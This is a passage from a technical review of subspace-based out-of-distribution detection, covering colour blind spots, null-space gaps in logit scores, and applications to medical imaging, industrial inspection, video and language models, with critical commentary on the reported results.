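A subspace score can also miss an unfamiliar input that varies in the same directions as familiar ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens with colour. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

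Anthony and colleagues asked whether detectors are better at finding an unexpected object when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. They tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on chest X-rays, skin photographs and pictures of industrial parts. They trained their main classifier, a ResNet-18, to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions using 25,266 images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The OOD images contained ink or colour charts, and the researchers sorted them by how close the colour of the ink or chart was to the average lesion colour.

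Most detectors did better on the similar colours than on the dissimilar ones. Averaged over ink and charts, AUROC was 7.1 percentage points lower on dissimilar colours for detectors that use hidden features, and 1.5 points lower for those that use the output or the last features. The table shows AUROC in per cent for several scores, where "CoP" is PCA on unit-length features.

| Score | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Charts, similar | Charts, dissimilar |
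|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 66.0 | 58.3 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| CoP | 71.7 | 65.8 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| NuSA | 75.0 | 75.0 | 56.2 | 53.2 |
| ViM | 75.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| GradOrth | 72.8 | 72.7 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| Softmax probability | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |

The large drops on ink are based on little data, because only 22 images had red ink, the one colour counted as similar. The confidence intervals account for variation from retraining with 25 random seeds, but not from the choice of images. The chart results use 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar images, and there the Mahalanobis score dropped by only 1.3 points.

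Two controlled experiments give stronger evidence that colour is the cause. In the first, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. Turning lesion-coloured charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%, and giving the other charts the average lesion colour raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%.

The second experiment changed the training images instead. The classifier detected enlarged hearts, which appear bright on X-rays, and the OOD images contained a small added square. The Mahalanobis AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, AUROC was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

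The results on industrial parts support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Eight of the OOD images of metal nuts had blue ink and eight had black, and the two inks were almost equally far from the nuts' average colour (40.9 and 45.1). The study's tables are also inconsistent about which of the two colours counts as similar.

The size of the effect depends on the detector's settings. Anthony and colleagues chose the best setting separately for each type of artefact, which requires OOD images. With the Mahalanobis score, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black in some layers but not in others.

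Missing the dissimilar colours can be a serious problem, because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by nine on images with black ink.

### The subspace behind the colour effect

To look for an explanation, Anthony and colleagues ran PCA on the training features of an early layer. For each principal direction, they measured how well a feature's coordinate separated similar from dissimilar artefact colours. Directions with more variance in the training data tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

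The Mahalanobis score and the reconstruction error give little or no weight to high-variance directions, so a colour change along those directions may barely affect either score.

This explains why a detector might miss a change of colour, but not why an artefact in a dissimilar colour would look more familiar than one in a similar colour. That would also require the similar-coloured artefacts to deviate more in the heavily weighted directions, or the dissimilar-coloured ones to look especially typical in some direction. The correlation does not test either possibility.

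The proposed remedy is to remove the five directions that best separate the colours and score what remains. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using colour charts, then tested their removal on ink. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% on dissimilar ink and hardly changed on similar ink (77.0% and 77.5%). Removing directions along which the dissimilar ink stood out should have made detection worse, so the improvement suggests that these images looked fairly typical along the removed directions, which diluted the evidence from the others.

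Removing directions doesn't help every detector, and removing too many makes detection worse. XOOD-M, a variant of the Mahalanobis approach, got worse on both kinds of ink. With ten directions removed instead of five, the ordinary Mahalanobis score fell to 53.7% on similar ink and 59.4% on dissimilar ink. The method also needs examples of artefacts in different colours, and it can't detect inputs that differ only along the removed directions.

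Random colour changes during training were less reliable, narrowing the gap for some detectors and widening it for others. The strongest changes also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

### Changes that leave the logits alone

Scores based on logits have a different blind spot, the null space of the last layer's weights W. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a vector from this null space to an input's features doesn't change the energy score. With 512-dimensional features and ten classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions.

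Changes outside the null space can also be hard to detect. If a feature moves a distance d perpendicular to the null space, the logit vector moves by at least d times the smallest nonzero singular value of W, and by exactly that much when the feature moves along the corresponding right singular vector. If that singular value is 0.1 and the feature moves 5 units in that direction, the logit vector moves by only 0.5, and the energy score changes by at most 0.5.

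A residual can detect such changes if familiar features rarely vary in the same direction. Null Space Analysis and the residual term in ViM have this advantage. But ViM misses changes that lie in both the null space and the principal subspace. In the CIFAR-10 network of Ndiour and colleagues, the 29 kept directions and the null space must share at least 19 dimensions. A Mahalanobis distance could still detect a large change in those dimensions, because it also measures distance within the subspace.

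Isaac-Medina and colleagues try to reduce the blind spot during training. One method inserts a linear layer that shortens the feature before classification, and another adds a loss term that increases the smallest singular value. They tested the approach on a 100-class subset of ImageNet by applying it to Dream-OOD, which trains with generated outlier images. The average FPR95 fell from 40.0% to 35.9%.

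The shorter feature has a smaller null space, but even with the extra layer, some changes to the original feature don't affect the logits. In the ten-class example, the map from 512 entries to ten logits still has a null space of at least 502 dimensions, however many linear layers it contains. Any benefit must come from changes in what the network learns.

### Imitating familiar vectors

The inputs in the examples so far resemble familiar ones by accident, but people can also craft inputs to do so. Seleznova and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner (2017) as evidence that OOD inputs can produce hidden-layer features that resemble familiar ones. If the resemblance is close enough, the features have no unusual residual.

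Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients are harder to imitate than features because they have many more dimensions. They cite no experiment for this claim, and it doesn't hold for the default version of GradPCA, whose gradients are repeated copies of the feature. If an input's feature resembles those of the training data, its whole gradient does too, even though the gradient may have millions of entries.

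The claim is more plausible for earlier layers, because the final feature doesn't determine their gradients. An unfamiliar input would have to match more quantities at once to pass as training data.

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how unfamiliar gradients behave. A random vector with 11.2 million entries would have a projection ratio of about 0.004 on a 200-dimensional subspace. But the SVHN gradients that Wu and colleagues tested against such a subspace had a ratio of about 0.49, although nobody had altered the images to deceive the network.

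## How do subspace scores fare outside standard image classification?

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Other settings may have few familiar examples, no labels or no classifier. A residual can still be computed there because it needs only the vectors of some familiar inputs, while scores that rely on logits or class means often can't be.

### Medical images

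*MaRS* tests residuals on medical images, using features from a general-purpose vision transformer whose weights stay fixed. An autoencoder takes the place of the projector. This small network compresses each 384-entry feature to 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns from familiar features alone, without labels. The residual r is the difference between the feature and its reconstruction, and the score is

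S(x) = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals of familiar images. This gives low-variance directions more weight.

The tests cover three kinds of image:

- **Microscopy (the MIDOG collection).** The familiar images are crops of cells from stained tissue. The OOD images come from different scanners, from other cancers and species (near), or from unrelated cell samples (far).
- **Chest X-rays.** Adults are familiar and children are OOD.
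- **Skin photographs.** The OOD images show lesions that arise from pigment-producing cells, and the familiar ones show other lesions.

The table gives AUROC in per cent. Mahalanobis++ is the version with normalised features.

| Score | MIDOG, scanner | MIDOG, near | MIDOG, far | X-ray | Skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 46.7 | 48.9 | 62.7 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
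| ViM | 45.8 | 47.0 | 76.3 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Autoencoder, plain residual length | 86.5 | 77.8 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 81.6 |
| PCA, plain residual length | 92.1 | 82.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 57.2 | 85.3 |
| MaRS | 93.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 |

With the same autoencoder, weighting the residual raised the average AUROC by about 4.5 percentage points. But the plain PCA residual is only one point behind MaRS, so most of that gain makes up for the autoencoder doing worse than PCA. The study didn't test a PCA residual with the same weighting, so it doesn't show whether the autoencoder helps.

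The lead over Mahalanobis++ is smaller still. The study reports it as statistically significant, but it counts three training runs on each of five test sets as 15 pairs, even though Mahalanobis++ gives the same result on a test set in every run. With only one pair per test set, a two-sided version of the same test can't produce a p-value below 6.25%.

ViM's result shows the risk of adding logits to a residual. On ImageNet, ViM beat both of its components, but on X-rays it had a lower AUROC than both softmax probability and the PCA residual. The X-ray classifier was a small linear layer trained on fixed features, and its confidence was a poor indicator of whether an image was in-distribution.

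To explain why weighting helps, the researchers examined the principal components of the MIDOG residuals. Fewer than a third of the components held over 90% of the variance. For each component, the researchers divided the mean squared deviation of OOD images by that of familiar images. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance components than in those that held the first 90% of the variance. OOD deviations were therefore largest relative to normal variation in the low-variance components, though not necessarily in absolute terms.

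The OOD images in this analysis were breast-cell samples from the far group, where even the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 99.9%, so weighting had almost nothing to improve. The skin images, on which no detector reached 60%, would have been a harder test. Their training set has only 1,535 images, or about four per dimension, and at that ratio chance alone can make the estimated weights differ by a factor of nine.

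MaRS also did worse on features taken after the transformer's final normalisation layer, while Mahalanobis++ and the PCA residual did better. The researchers argue that normalisation evens out the variances, which makes the low-variance directions harder to distinguish. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis++ also divides by variance.

### Factory inspection

In industrial inspection, the anomaly in an image may be a scratch a few millimetres long, and there may be only a handful of images of faultless products to compare it with. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026) showed in *SubspaceAD* that ordinary PCA works well under these conditions.

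SubspaceAD uses DINOv2, the network trained without labels that Yang and colleagues used to enrich their classifiers. DINOv2 divides a 672-by-672-pixel image into 2,304 patches, and SubspaceAD averages each patch's 1,536-entry features over seven middle layers. It then runs PCA on the averaged features from one to four normal images and 30 rotated copies of each, keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance. A patch's score is its squared residual. The image's score is the average over the highest-scoring 1% of patches, so the many normal patches around a small defect don't dilute it.

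Scoring patches also solves the shortage of samples. One image and its rotated copies provide 71,424 vectors, or about 46 per dimension, although many are near-duplicates.

The next table compares SubspaceAD with two methods that store normal patches and search them for nearest neighbours. The scores are AUROC percentages for separating defective from normal images in the MVTec-AD (15 kinds of object and surface) and VisA (12 kinds of object) datasets.

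| Method | MVTec-AD, 1 image | MVTec-AD, 4 images | VisA, 1 image | VisA, 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 83.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
| AnomalyDINO | 96.6 | 97.7 | 87.4 | 92.6 |
| SubspaceAD | 97.1 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 94.7 |

On MVTec-AD with one image, SubspaceAD leads AnomalyDINO by less than its own standard deviation across five runs (0.9 points). Its lead on VisA is much clearer, but may come partly from its larger encoder. SubspaceAD used a version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters, while the largest AnomalyDINO model that Lendering and colleagues list has 303 million, and they found that larger encoders detect defects better. With all the normal training images, AnomalyDINO was slightly ahead on MVTec-AD (99.5% against 99.2%) and slightly behind on VisA (97.6% against 98.2%). With that many images, AnomalyDINO has to store around a million vectors per VisA category,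 whereas SubspaceAD typically needs less than a megabyte.

A frozen general-purpose encoder suits this method for two reasons. First, it wasn't trained to classify the products, so training did not push it to discard details such as surface texture. Results from different layers support this explanation. With four normal images per category, the middle layers had an AUROC of 94.1% on VisA, compared with 89.3% for the last layer alone, where local detail tends to give way to information about the kind of object. Second, the encoder can represent a wide variety of images, but patches of one defect-free product use only a small part of that range, which leaves many directions in which a defect can show up.

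The number of directions hardly mattered for thresholds between 95% and 99%. At 100%, AUROC with one image fell to 45.6% on MVTec-AD and 35.3% on VisA. Keeping every direction makes all residuals zero except for rounding errors, so the detector would fail wherever the anomalies were. The drop therefore doesn't confirm that anomalies lie mainly outside the subspace, as Lendering and colleagues say it does.

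SubspaceAD has no information about where a patch should be. If a transistor is missing from a circuit board, the exposed board may look like normal background. The rotated copies can also make a defect look normal. A wrongly rotated transistor counts as a defect in MVTec-AD, so Lendering and colleagues left out the rotations for that category. Including the rotations lowered AUROC with one normal image from 96.6% to 89.1%, because the subspace then contained the defect.

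### Learning from unlabelled images

In both of these applications the encoder stays fixed. ProSub, by Wallin and colleagues, instead uses a subspace score during training to decide which unlabelled training images belong to known classes. Repeating PCA on all the data as the features change would take too long, so ProSub keeps a running average of each class's labelled features and uses the subspace they span.

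ProSub scores an image by the cosine of the angle between its feature and this span. To convert the score into a probability that the image is familiar, ProSub fits one Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1, to the scores of familiar images and another to those of OOD images, then applies Bayes' theorem. If half the images are familiar and a score of 0.9 is four times as likely among familiar images as among OOD images, an image with that score has an 80% chance of being familiar.

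ProSub had an AUROC of 98% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, 10,000 labels, and CIFAR-10 as the source of unknown classes, compared with 92% for the best competitor. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 1,000 labels, it scored 92%, slightly below the best competitor's 93%. These results aren't comparable with those of detectors that train only on ID data, because ProSub also trained on unlabelled images of the unknown classes.

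A more informative experiment compares the angle with the energy score on two kinds of network. The first is ProSub before it starts pushing OOD features away from the subspace, and the second is an ordinary classifier trained with labels for all familiar images and no OOD images. The table gives AUROC in per cent. In the last two columns, 50 ImageNet classes are familiar and 50 are unknown.

| Score | CIFAR-100, ProSub | CIFAR-100, ordinary | ImageNet, ProSub | ImageNet, ordinary |
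|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 65 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Angle to the class means | 92 | 73 | 93 | 58 |

The angle is far better than energy on ProSub's network but clearly worse on the ordinary one. Wallin and colleagues attribute the difference to self-supervision, a loss term that needs no labels and trains the network to predict the direction of an image's feature from a heavily altered copy. Since this term also applies to images of unknown classes, the network probably learns to represent those classes in separate directions. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, removing self-supervision lowered AUROC from 98% to 87%, while removing the term that pushes OOD features away lowered it only to 96%.

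The self-supervised loss depends on a feature's direction but not its length, which may be why the angle also beat the plain residual. On the ImageNet classes, the residual had an AUROC of only 63%. The largest cosine with any single class mean reached 91%, and using the subspace added two points, so most of the benefit came from ignoring length.

### Video with sound

*Extremely Simple Out-of-distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a residual to choose between two classifiers. The system names the class of activity or sound in a video clip, even if it knows that class only from a text description. One classifier handles classes with training clips and the other handles the rest, so the system must first decide which group a clip belongs to.

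Two fixed encoders produce a visual and an audio vector, which the method joins into a single vector z with 1,536 entries. The score is

S(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j) − γ‖z − Pz‖

This is close to ViM, but the residual comes from the encoders' output instead of the trained classifier's last layer, so training the classifier can't remove the directions the residual depends on. The table shows AUROC in per cent on three video collections.

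| Score | VGGSound | UCF | ActivityNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual alone | 68.7 | 91.3 | 67.3 |
| Energy alone | 82.0 | 80.4 | 71.0 |
| Both | 84.3 | 95.4 | 77.6 |

As on ImageNet, neither part of the score is better everywhere, and the sum beats both. The improvement carries over to the final task. When both used the same classifier for unseen classes, the score gave higher overall accuracy than a specially trained detector on two of the three collections and nearly matched it on the third.

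The weight γ and the number of directions differ between the collections. Liu and colleagues used 64 directions for VGGSound and 256 for the other two, the values that gave the highest AUROC in their sensitivity test. Computing AUROC requires clips from unseen classes, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. They didn't test ViM's rule for setting the weight using only familiar data.

### Language models

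Few studies detect unfamiliar prompts by projecting a language model's internal vectors onto a subspace of reference data, and none appears to use gradients. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) comes closest to the image methods. It measures the angle between the activation at a prompt's last token (a word or part of a word) and the first principal component of the activations of safe prompts. This is a projection ratio with k = 1, although the study also examines up to four components. Harmful prompts may resemble the model's training data, so they are OOD only relative to the chosen safe prompts.

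*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) detects out-of-domain questions in systems that look up documents before answering. It uses selected principal components of the question's embedding, a vector that represents the whole text. Its baselines were ViM, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ODIN, a modified softmax score. Nearest neighbours had comparable accuracy on some of the four datasets but used all 768 dimensions, so the main benefit of the subspace on those datasets was a smaller vector.

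Several methods from image classification don't transfer directly to language models. A language model's logits represent possible next tokens rather than kinds of prompt, so GradPCA has no obvious class means from which to build its subspace. The vocabulary size is also usually much larger than the feature dimension, so the last layer generally lacks the null space that NuSA needs.

A prompt also produces one vector per token, and averaging them can hide what is unusual. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while OOD texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so both average to about zero. But the familiar and OOD tokens lie along different diagonals, so computing a residual for each token, as SubspaceAD does for each patch, would separate them easily.

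The method in *AP-OOD* learns which tokens to emphasise. For a model that summarises BBC news, its average FPR95 on four other kinds of text was 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for a Mahalanobis score on averaged tokens and 60.6% for nearest neighbours. The comparison didn't include a subspace residual, either per token or averaged.

Gradients are harder still because of their size. For a model with eight billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, so storing 200 directions, the number Wu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, would take 3.2 TB. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) avoids this by assuming that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent, so it needs only the norm of the full gradient. It also points out that the training data needed for a better estimate is usually unavailable.

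Related detectors give mixed evidence about whether residuals would work on text. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next. Like MaRS, it finds the clearest anomalies where normal variation is low. But in *Text-ADBench* (2025), which compares detectors on language-model embeddings, nearest neighbours did best on average over eight datasets. Autoencoders, the method most similar to a subspace residual in that comparison, had no advantage over simpler methods.

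*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) identifies two problems that could affect any of these scores, one of which is text length. One detector's AUROC for spam fell from 91.9% to 53.0% once the spam and normal messages had similar lengths, so it had mostly been measuring length.

The second problem is that a score can rank abnormal inputs as more normal than the normal ones. Saghir summarised each text by nine numbers describing how a small language model's activations change between layers, then measured a Mahalanobis-type distance from normal texts. On hate speech, this distance had an AUROC of 44.4%, below chance, although a classifier trained with labels on the same nine numbers reached 64.4%. The centre of the hateful texts was farther from the reference than the centre of the normal ones, but the hateful texts were also more alike. A group's mean squared distance is the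 squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre, and the hateful texts' smaller spread outweighed the greater distance of their centre.

The same identity holds for squared residuals. Suppose familiar prompts have a mean residual of length 1 and a variance of 8 outside the subspace, while unfamiliar prompts have a mean residual of length 2 and a variance of 3. The mean squared residual is then 1² + 8 = 9 for the familiar prompts and 2² + 3 = 7 for the unfamiliar prompts, so a detector that flags long residuals could rank the two groups in the wrong order.
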